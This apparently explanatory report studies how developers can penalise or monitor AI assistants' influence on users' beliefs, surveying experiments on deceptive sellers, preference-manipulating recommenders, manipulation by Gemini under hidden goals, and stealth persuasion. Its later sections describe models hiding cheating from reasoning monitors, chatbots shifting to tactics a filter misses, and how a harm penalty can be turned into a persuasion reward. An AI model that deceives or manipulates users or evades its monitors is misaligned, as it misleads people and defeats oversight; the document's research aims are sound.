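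The four replies about a herbal supplement show how the choice of reference affects the penalty. The user was initially 50% confident that the supplement cures insomnia, and the evidence supports 20%. Suppose the task-success scores are 0.6 for A (accurate), 0.9 for B (flattering), 0.3 for C (evasive) and 0.6 for D (an invented statistic). Suppose also that harm is the distance between the forecast and the reference, as a fraction of the 100-point scale, and that λ is 4, a heavy penalty. The table gives this distance in points for each forecast and five possible references. The references of 65 and 25 are invented for the example.

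| Reference belief | A (30) | B (70) | C (50) | D (20) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's belief beforehand (50) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 | C |
| What the evidence supports (20) | 10 | 50 | 30 | 0 | D |
| What the user would have believed without the assistant (65) | 35 | 5 | 15 | 45 | B |
| The result of informed deliberation (25) | 5 | 45 | 25 | 5 | A and D tie |
| What the user endorses straight afterwards (equal to the forecast) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

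The accurate reply scores highest with only one reference, where it ties with the reply that contains the invented statistic. A light penalty gives even worse results, since with λ at 0.5 the flattering reply scores highest with every reference.

These distances would be less informative if the forecasts were as inaccurate as GPT-4o's in the PUPPET study, which were typically off by 20 points. Suppose that users' actual final beliefs scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 20 points. Ignoring the ends of the scale, reply A would then leave users about 18 points from the evidence on average, D about 16 and B about 50. A penalty based on such forecasts could still discourage B, but it would be based on a 10-point gap between A and D when the actual average gap would be about 2.

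### Staying close to what the user already believed

When harm is measured against the user's earlier belief, a heavy penalty favours the evasive reply, as the table shows. This is true even though the earlier belief seems a neutral reference, since the developer doesn't have to decide what is true.

Serving a user's initial preferences can also trap them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed AI systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who wants to see them only when he is a conspiracy theorist. If Bob starts out sceptical, a system that serves his initial preferences doesn't show them to him. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing them to him, and if he drifts away from the theories by himself,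 its best policy is to draw him back.

A penalty could grow with the distance between the user's current belief and the one they held earlier in a long conversation. If the user read a good article halfway through and changed their mind, the assistant could then raise its reward by talking them out of their new view.

A developer can allow for such changes by using the belief the user would have reached without the assistant as the reference. This reference is only as good as the user's other sources of information. In the table, the user would have read glowing testimonials and ended at 65, so the flattering reply counts as doing almost no harm. It is also impossible to observe what a particular user would have believed without the assistant, and a randomised control group gives only the average.

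### A penalty on changes in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) combined these two references and tested them on simulated users of a recommender system. At each step, the system showed a user a selection of items and the user chose one. The items shown also changed the user's preferences at the next step.

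The researchers first trained a model to forecast those changes, using 7,500 records of ten choices each. The records contained the selections and the choices but not the preferences behind them, so the model had to infer preferences that would explain each next choice, based on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers could then run the model forward, one simulated choice at a time, to forecast how a new recommender would affect users before anyone deployed it.

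Carroll and colleagues then defined two "safe" paths for a user's preferences. One was no change at all. The other was the path the preferences would take if the recommender picked items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. They measured the distance from a safe path like this:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender being tested, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is their preferences on the safe path. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone who holds them, and E averages over possible histories. D is large when the items suit the user's preferences under the tested recommender but would not suit their preferences on the safe path.

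The penalised recommender's reward gave equal weight to each chosen item's value under the user's current preferences (engagement), their initial preferences and their preferences on the random path. The table gives the totals for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, all measured with the simulated users' true preferences.

| Trained with | Penalty | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-path preferences | Sum |
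|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | No | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Simulated users | Yes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| The learned model of users | No | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| The learned model of users | Yes | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drove users towards one set of preferences, because users with those preferences chose more predictably and so engaged more. The penalty mostly prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30% for recommenders trained with the simulated users and by 14% for those trained with the learned model. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it.

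A real company could not observe its users' preferences, so it would have to use the learned model to evaluate its recommenders too. The model ranked the last two recommenders in the table correctly, and its estimate of the penalised one's sum, 15.15, was close to the true figure. Its forecasts were least accurate for the unpenalised one, which did the most harm. It estimated that recommender's sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

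The researchers deliberately built a setting in which a recommender could do better by changing people's preferences, so the results do not show how often real recommenders do this. They also warn against simply keeping preferences static, which is one reason they combined several references.

An assistant has no obvious equivalent of the random recommender, since random replies would be gibberish. A conversation about something unrelated might serve instead.

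### Measuring distance from the truth

For factual questions, a developer can use the truth as the reference, so that correcting a false belief lowers the penalty. But a lie can bring someone closer to the truth than an honest answer would, as reply D does in the example.

One remedy is to penalise only movement away from the truth. Replies A, C and D then incur no penalty, so their rewards depend only on task success. The reply with the invented statistic no longer scores higher than the accurate one, but nothing makes it score lower. The drawback is that the assistant gets no reward for correcting a false belief beyond what task success provides.

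Penalising the average distance between a user's beliefs and the truth rewards overconfidence. The truth counts as 100 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose that 80% of the claims in some field are true. A user who is 80% confident in each one is well calibrated, but their average distance from the truth is 32 points, compared with 20 for a user who is certain that every claim is true. Squaring each distance before averaging solves this, because the average is then lowest for the calibrated user (1,600, compared with 2,000 for the certain user).

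Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model with a truth-based penalty. They call their measure belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (‖φ − b_end‖₁ − ‖φ − b_start‖₁) / n

φ is a list of facts, each with the value 1 if true and 0 if false. The two b terms are the listener's beliefs about those facts at the end and the start of the conversation, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent. The double bars add up the distances across all the facts.

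In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement but is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood. If the buyer starts out wrong about one of these five facts and is wrong about three after four messages from the seller, the seller's score is (3 − 1) / 4, or 0.5. The score is negative if the buyer ends up better informed. The researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 when reporting them.

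To check whether the measure matched people's idea of deception, 20 annotators rated 60 dialogues from four tasks. The other three tasks were giving nutrition advice, raising money for a charity and dividing up a set of items. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with the ratings, compared with 0.672 for the count of messages that a judge model considered deceptive and 0.609 for the count of false statements.

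A measure that ignored the truth and only added up how far the listener's beliefs moved did nearly as well, at 0.738. With 60 dialogues, the 0.788 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.87, so this test provides little evidence that comparing beliefs with the truth improved the match. Total movement would probably do much worse on a mixture of honest and dishonest speakers, because honest corrections can also cause large shifts.

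Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the seller. The table gives averages with standard deviations. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and KTO trains a model on examples marked as good or bad.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Llama's standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
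| Imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| KTO to raise task reward | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| KTO to lower misalignment | 0.39 ± 0.27 | 0.28 ± 0.20 |
| KTO for both aims | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.20 |
| PPO to lower misalignment | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

PPO reduced misalignment by nearly 78%, from 0.49 in the instruction-tuned version to 0.11. Task reward also fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Some of that loss may come from the training itself rather than from greater honesty, because the model that KTO trained to raise task reward also ended at 0.40. Training the model to imitate filtered dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 with no loss of task reward.

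The standard deviations are large because conversations varied widely. With a standard deviation of 0.21 around an average of 0.11, some buyers still came away much worse informed than others. The model trained with KTO for both aims, which most closely matches the formula at the start of this section, only got down to 0.29.

The rescaling makes the absolute levels hard to interpret. If it was linear, a score of 0.5 means the buyer ended up no better or worse informed than before. In that case, the instruction-tuned seller had little net effect on the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs, and the PPO seller had learned to inform people.

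The experiment was also easier than open conversation in two respects. First, the listener was a language model whose instructions gave it no reason to suspect deception, and another model estimated its beliefs. Second, the experiment involved only five facts, all with known yes-or-no answers. An assistant giving advice about a career or a diagnosis has no such list to compare the user's beliefs with.

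When the facts are separate yes-or-no matters and the listener is trusting, telling the truth is the easiest way to make a belief accurate, so there is little incentive to lie for a true conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues describe how that incentive could arise if the facts were connected. Suppose a small house has many bedrooms and the buyer mainly cares about bedrooms. A seller who lies that the house is big may lead the buyer to conclude, correctly, that it has many bedrooms. A truthful remark about the number of bathrooms could also make a buyer assume there are bedrooms that don't exist. The researchers left such connections out because human annotators would have struggled to judge them reliably, so the results do not show what the penalty would do when facts are connected.

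### Informed deliberation as the reference

Many questions, such as whether a country should tax wealth more heavily, have no correct answer against which to measure a change in belief. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups and questions competing experts. The organisers survey participants' views before and after. This comparison is appealing because people who disagree about policy may still agree that such deliberation is a fair way to change one's mind.

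The researchers took the results of four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on voting, energy, taxes, benefits and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed one of the polls' topics, and the rest, as a control group, talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

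On a scale from 0 to 10, views moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions and absent in the control group, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it. The six models had very similar effects.

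Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

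A penalty based on average shifts would miss such a difference. Suppose two users start at 30 and 70, and deliberation would bring them to 45 and 55. An assistant that flatters both might move them to 20 and 80. The average is 50 in every case, so the assistant would match the poll's average even though it pushed the users apart when deliberation would have brought them closer together.

Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not use their benchmark as a training target, partly because a model can produce the same shifts by different means. The polls also become dated. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. An assistant that gave people newer and better information might move them in the opposite direction from the poll, and would then be penalised for informing them accurately. Few questions have a suitable poll, and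 a user's question about a supplement is unlikely to have one.

### What the user would endorse on reflection

Rational persuasion leaves people with beliefs they still accept after thinking them over, so the user's considered judgement could serve as the reference. A developer could estimate it in advance or ask the user later.

Estimating what a thoughtful person would believe invites paternalism. A user may understand that most restaurants fail and still want to open one. If the developer has decided that a thoughtful person would be more pessimistic, training rewards the assistant for pressing the user until they become more pessimistic too. Shen and colleagues point out that steering someone away from a choice they have considered can benefit society and still be paternalistic towards that person.

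The PUPPET data also suggest that well-meant steering is hard to forecast. When the adviser had a benign hidden aim and the user's personal profile, the correlations between forecast and real belief shifts were only 0.18 to 0.34, the lowest of any condition for each of the four forecasters. With a harmful aim and a profile, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54. A penalty based on such forecasts would therefore be least reliable for an assistant that manipulates people for their own good.

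Asking the user afterwards is unreliable because someone who has just come to believe something usually endorses it, so even a harmful reply will usually appear harmless (see the last row of the first table). Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health instead, because that is easier. Alice would then eat badly, feel content and approve of what the assistant did.

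*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to make later judgements more trustworthy by showing the evaluator what happened next. Its chatbot advised shoppers who could not see the products' features. In ordinary training on feedback, the shopper rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, so the rating depends on how good they expect the purchase to be. The chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In hindsight simulation, the rating comes after a language model has simulated the purchase and revealed, for example, whether the television has the resolution the shopper wanted.

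The method is based on the idea that the chatbot's claims can affect what the shopper buys but not how well the product works. The simulation therefore takes the product's features from the true list, not from what the chatbot said. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot cannot increase them by lying, so it has no incentive to try.

The simulation also has to run far enough for the consequences to show. If later outcomes count for less by a factor of γ at each step, stopping after N steps can distort a comparison between two policies by at most:

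γ^(N+1) × (best outcome − worst outcome) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and each step's outcome is worth between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps but less than 0.05 after 50. A simulation would have to be very long to capture harm that takes years to appear.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from a larger language model simulating the shopper, then tested two of them on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants picked from a short menu of questions and received prewritten answers. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

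| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why the usual approach fails, since people liked the misleading chatbot just as much until they found out what they had bought. The method worked fairly well even with a poor simulator. In a test with simulated shoppers, a small Llama model trained on immediate feedback had an average utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback raised it to 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes and to 0.12 when the small model simulated them itself.

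This approach judges a reply by the results of the user's decision instead of by a reference belief. It would discourage the flattering reply about the supplement, because the simulated user would buy the supplement and still sleep badly. However, it would not discourage the invented statistic, because a user who believed the statistic would save their money and have nothing to regret.

Shopping also suits the method unusually well because the shopper's requirement is fixed in advance. The chatbot can't talk someone who needs an 8K television into being satisfied with a 4K one. Alice's assistant, by contrast, changed what she wanted, so a longer simulation would only have shown her enjoying more fast food. False beliefs about politics or other people may never lead to an outcome that exposes them, and a simulator could reveal the mistake only if it already had the correct information.

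### Influence or inaction

The example of Alice and Bob is part of a more general argument, in which Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. The objectives differ in which judgement counts: the person's at the start, at each moment, at the end, or as it would have been without the system. One objective instead uses a "privileged" standard that the designer considers correct. This includes coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

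Scoring a system at each moment by the person's preferences at that moment rewards it for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though the method sounds respectful. The first conspiracy video loses the system 100 points because Bob still dislikes such videos. Each later one earns 100 because he now enjoys them, so over three or more steps the system gains more points than it loses.

Using Bob's initial preferences avoids that outcome but fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable. Becoming a poet changes his preferences, so judging a system by a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that it will leave those preferences unchanged.

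Making a system look less far ahead does not reliably help either. A system that considers only the next step cannot carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it also overlooks delayed harms. For example, it may keep offering clickbait because users don't lose trust until later.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows an action plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the sceptic and the conspiracy theorist disagree about everything the system could do, so it must do nothing. An assistant under a similar rule could correct a false belief only if the user would welcome the correction both before and after it, so it could not correct the people who most needed it.

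Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits unwanted influence or risks making the system useless. They use small invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They are still fairly hopeful about what is possible in practice, since people manage to help one another acceptably without solving the problem in theory.

The dilemma is milder for factual beliefs than for preferences, because clinical trials can settle whether a supplement works, whereas no outside fact settles whether Derek should want to be a poet. On questions with good evidence, a developer could penalise the assistant for predicted shifts towards false beliefs. On the rest, it could let the assistant explain the considerations. The developer would still have to judge which questions belong in which group.

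### Turning the penalty into a reward

If λ is negative, the formula rewards the assistant for the harm it was supposed to prevent. When the reference is the evidence and λ is −1, the flattering reply about the supplement scores 1.4 and the accurate one scores 0.7. When the reference is the user's earlier belief, a negative λ rewards large shifts in either direction. A negative λ applied to belief misalignment would train a seller to leave buyers with beliefs that are as wrong as possible.

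Someone who wants to persuade people does not even need to change the sign. The supplement's manufacturer could keep λ positive and set the reference belief to 100. With distance measured in points, the formula becomes:

reward = task success − λ × (100 − forecast belief)

= task success + λ × forecast belief − 100λ

The last term is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect which one earns the most. The rest rewards the assistant for making the user believe in the supplement, even though the training code would still appear to contain a penalty for harm. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor a similar reward for raising the juror's belief in guilt.

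The manufacturer also has the easier task, because it only has to decide which way to push. A developer who wants restraint needs a defensible reference for every belief the assistant might affect. Carroll and colleagues argue that, for influence in general, existing methods make it simple to reward a system for a chosen effect on people, but that it is much harder to stop the system from having unwanted effects.

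## Using the forecast to monitor an assistant

A developer can also use forecasts only to monitor an assistant's effect on its users, without changing the reward. The forecaster predicts how far a user's belief has moved or will move, and people decide what to do about the worrying cases. The developer can apply the forecaster to one reply, to one conversation, or to a whole version of the model by averaging over thousands of conversations. Random forecast errors matter most for a single reply and tend to cancel out in a large average.

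### One reply at a time

A monitor can stop a user from seeing a harmful reply only if it checks the reply before the assistant sends it. But it then has to forecast the reply's effect without seeing the user's reaction, and in the tests on ChangeMyView, forecasts of this kind did little better than guessing.

False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, and its errors on different replies are independent. In a conversation with seven replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If every flag blocked a reply, the monitor would interrupt about half of harmless conversations of that length.

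Checking each reply separately can miss gradual influence. If ten replies each move a user's belief 3 points in the same direction, the total shift is 30 points, but no single reply would trigger an alarm set at 20. To catch this, the forecaster has to estimate the shift since the conversation began.

### One conversation at a time

After a conversation has ended, the forecaster can use the user's messages, and a reviewer can read the whole exchange. The main difficulty is that harmful conversations are probably rare. Suppose that an assistant has 100,000 conversations, of which 1% are harmful, and that the monitor flags 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest.

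| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,500 | 89,500 | 100,000 |

Only 600 of the 10,500 flags are right, or about 6%. At five minutes each, the flagged conversations would take 875 hours to review, and 400 harmful conversations would still go unnoticed.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

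Here p is the share of conversations that are harmful, s is the share of harmful ones that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. When p is small, f matters much more than s. In the example, catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 9%, whereas cutting f from 10% to 1% would raise it to 38%.

Even a rate of 1% may be too high. Sharma and colleagues found severe cases of possible belief distortion in fewer than one in a thousand of the Claude conversations they studied. At a rate of one in a thousand, the same monitor would produce 60 correct flags and 9,990 false ones.

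*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested detectors of covert influence, such as undisclosed advertising and invented social consensus. The researchers generated 4,000 prompts and had small language models slip such influence into half of the replies. In each case the influence was explicit in the text of a single reply, which should have made it easy to detect. Conventional classifiers still did very badly on some kinds of influence when the topic differed from those in their training data. Language models acting as judges either raised too many false alarms or missed rare cases, and using more capable models did not solve the problem.

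A weak monitor can still save reviewers time if they treat a flag as a reason to read the conversation, not as proof of harm. In the example, 1,000 flagged conversations would contain about 57 harmful ones, compared with 10 in a random 1,000. The developer could also run a second monitor on the flagged conversations. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 360 harmful and 990 harmless conversations would remain, so 27% of them would be harmful. The second monitor would also discard 240 harmful conversations that the first had caught. However, two monitors built on similar language models would probably make many of the same mistakes.

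### One model version at a time

Before replacing one version of an assistant with another, a developer could compare the average forecasts for the two. If forecasts vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging over 10,000 conversations per version gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for the difference. So even a forecaster that is unreliable for individual users might detect a one-point difference between versions.

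Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. In the PUPPET study, the four forecasters' average errors ranged from 1.6 points too low to 2.8 points too high. If a forecaster is wrong by the same amount for both versions of the assistant, the error cancels out when the developer compares them. But a new version may write in a style that the forecaster misjudges, and then the developer cannot tell a change in influence from a change in the forecaster's error.

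An average can also hide harm to a small group. If a new version moves 2% of its users 30 points away from the truth and doesn't affect the rest, the average shift is only 0.6 points. Developers therefore need to look at the largest predicted shifts and at separate groups of users, but these samples are smaller, so false alarms become more likely again.

Because of these problems, a developer has to check the forecasts against what happens to real people.

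### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments of this kind with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, personal finance and health. At the start and end, participants rated their view from 0 to 100, for example by saying how much of a sum they would put into a risky fund. Between the two ratings, about two thirds discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges, and the rest turned over cards with one-sided information.

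In every conversation, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one option. In half of the conversations, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they instead told it not to invent information or deceive.

The researchers then measured how often the model manipulates (propensity) and how well its influence works (efficacy). To estimate propensity, they had a judge model look for eight tactics, including false promises, false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear, and calculated the share of replies that contained at least one. They measured efficacy by comparing changes in belief and behaviour with those of the people who saw the cards.

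In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. A hidden goal alone can therefore be enough to produce manipulation, but the 8.8% rate does not apply to ordinary use, because an assistant would not normally have such a goal.

The efficacy results looked quite different. In the table, the "instructed" model was told to manipulate and the "goal-only" model was not.

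| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | Both above cards | Instructed highest, then goal-only, then cards | Goal-only below cards |
| Switched sides | Both above cards | Both above cards | Instructed above goal-only and cards |
| Agreed to a further step, such as signing a petition | Both above cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
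| Gave up or staked some of their bonus | No clear difference | Both above cards | No clear difference |

In public policy, the instructed model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the goal-only model but was no more effective. A monitor that measured belief change would have rated the two about the same, even though one that counted tactics would have rated the instructed model far worse. A developer needs both kinds of monitor, since manipulation can wrong people even when it fails to change their minds.

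People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so in conversations where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's environment. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have appealed to guilt or fear when someone was already resisting.

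The measures of efficacy are fairly crude. A participant who moved from 51 to 49 could count as having switched sides, while one who moved from 90 to 55 would not, even though a belief forecaster would treat the second shift as much larger. The model was also compared with one-sided cards, which could themselves be persuasive, so "no clear difference" does not show that the model had no influence. The cards were unusually effective in the health experiments.

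Results from one setting did not reliably predict results in others. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model also used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so a developer who tests only on simulated users could misjudge both how often the model uses these tactics and how effective it is.

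Google now assesses its major models for manipulation before releasing them. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and includes testing by outside organisations.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

All these participants knew that they had to discuss a particular subject. In ordinary use, people choose what to talk about, and politics may come up only occasionally. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this situation with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

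Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, had reached a similar view shortly before. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect an election and an advert is not a conversation. Tadepalli also gives a more relevant example,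 in which one campaign had chatbots text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those were still engaged an hour later, or about two or three of every thousand people the campaign tried to reach.

An assistant that people already use every day does not have to compete for their attention in this way. The stealth chatbot shared this advantage but still had little effect, so the field experiment is better evidence that the danger in ordinary use may be small.

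The chatbot result does not cover every kind of influence. The effect may have been small partly because the chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise. An assistant trained to maximise belief shift might learn to raise the topic itself. The chatbot also argued against what people already thought, whereas the Claude conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues mostly confirmed users' suspicions. People may also be easier to influence on everyday questions than on economic policy. In the PUPPET study, ratings moved by 15.7 points on average after one conversation, although many of those changes were in directions nobody intended.

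A very small effect could still matter if one assistant pushed many people the same way. Suppose that 10 million voters all use it, half of them on each side of an issue, and that it leads 1% of those on one side, or 50,000 people, to switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the gap changes by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. That would reverse a result of 50.4% to 49.6%, but it would not change the outcome of most votes. The calculation assumes that the effect is real and lasts until the vote.

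### How many people it takes to detect a small shift

A trial that compares two groups of equal size needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The formula gives about 120 people per group for the open conversation's effect of 0.36, and about 13,600 per group for the stealth effect of 0.034.

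The field experiment had 3,160 people in three groups, or about 1,050 per group if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a standard error of about 0.044, which is larger than the estimated stealth effect. The true effect could therefore be zero or around three times the estimate. It is very unlikely to be close to 0.36, so the main contrast in the results holds.

Asking people for their views beforehand makes a trial more precise. If the initial and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the initial ones cuts the number of participants needed by 64%, to about 4,900 per group. That is still large for a university, but a company could run the trial while gradually releasing a new version, when some users have it and others do not. If only 10% of users answered the survey questions, the company would need to invite 49,000 people per group. It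 would also have to check that the new version had not changed who was willing to answer.

A monitor that checks single conversations could not detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations spread over eight weeks. If people's attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, that effect is about one point in total. The best forecaster in the PUPPET study was typically off by 20 points on a single conversation.

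### How a monitor becomes a target

A monitor is most trustworthy when nobody has trained the assistant to satisfy it. Putting the monitor's output into the reward is the most direct way to lose that independence. The assistant may then stop doing harm, or it may learn to do harm that the monitor misses, and either change improves the score.

Models have learned to evade a monitor of their written reasoning when trained against it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* summarises a study of coding tasks in which reading a model's reasoning detected cheating far more accurately than watching only its actions. But when training put direct pressure on the reasoning, models quickly learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

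The comparison with belief forecasts is only partly right. A model can stop writing about cheating and still cheat, because its written reasoning is separate from the act. A belief forecaster reads the same messages that influence the user, so to evade it an assistant has to find messages that change users' beliefs more than the forecaster predicts. Forecasters make large errors, so such messages probably exist, but learning to find them may take more training than learning to leave out a sentence. The pressure to find them also depends on what else the assistant is rewarded for. Misleading users raises a sales assistant's reward, but does little for an assistant rewarded for correct code.

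Williams and colleagues' booking experiment is a closer parallel in this respect. Their filter only chose which conversations the chatbot learned from and added nothing to the reward, but the chatbot still switched to a tactic that the filter was worse at recognising.

A developer can also optimise for a monitor's score without training on it, by repeatedly choosing the model version that scores best. Suppose that across 12 versions, true average harm and the monitor's error each have a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow a bell curve, the version with the lowest reading will appear about 2.3 points less harmful than average. About 1.15 points of that will be real improvement, and the rest will be the monitor's error.

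Testing the chosen version again on new conversations reveals errors that came from the particular sample, but not errors the forecaster makes consistently. If the forecaster underestimates the effect of flattery, versions that influence people through flattery will keep getting good scores. Each time the developer builds another 12 versions from the winner and chooses again, the flattery can increase. This should happen more slowly than in reinforcement learning, which would use the monitor's scores on thousands of separate replies.

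### Keeping the monitor out of training

The obvious precaution is to keep the monitor's scores out of the reward and the selection of training data, even when the forecaster is a separate model from the assistant. A developer who uses a forecaster's predictions to penalize the assistant in training can therefore no longer treat that forecaster as an independent monitor. A low average forecast would then show that training had lowered the forecasts, but not whether users were any better informed.

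A monitor is useful only if someone acts on what it flags. Suppose reviewers read the flagged conversations and find that an assistant exaggerates because part of its reward comes from sales. The developer can remove that part of the reward and retrain the assistant without using the forecasts. The monitor then influences the assistant only through the reviewers' diagnosis, so the assistant has much less opportunity to learn the forecaster's particular mistakes. Adding the flagged conversations to the training data as examples of what to avoid would be quicker, but it would train the assistant against the monitor.

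Developers could use one monitor for everyday work and reserve another for a final check before release. The reserved monitor loses its value if they keep submitting versions until one passes. If each harmful version independently has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A record of how many versions the developer submitted would let an outsider judge how much to trust a pass.

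The final check could also be a trial that asks users what they believe. This would avoid the forecaster's errors, but repeatedly testing new versions would still favour ones that passed by luck. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers will be tempted to rely on forecasts between them. Each trial would also show whether the forecaster still predicts the current assistant's effects as well as it predicted those of earlier versions.

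## When a forecaster is rewarded for predicting its own effects

Developers can measure a forecaster's accuracy in trials where users report their beliefs, and they may want to train the forecaster on the results. If the same model also writes the replies, it can earn a reward for accuracy by making users' beliefs easier to predict, as well as by getting better at predicting them. This can happen even though rewarding accuracy seems safer than rewarding persuasion, since the model gets no extra reward for moving beliefs in a particular direction.

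### Why pushing users can make forecasts more accurate

Suppose an assistant sends a reply and privately forecasts the user's final belief, and training subtracts the squared error of the forecast from its reward. If the final beliefs of users who read that reply have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, a forecast of f has:

expected squared error = (f − m)² + s²

The best forecast is the average, which leaves an error of s². Without more information about individual users, the assistant cannot reduce this error by forecasting better, but it can reduce it by giving a different reply.

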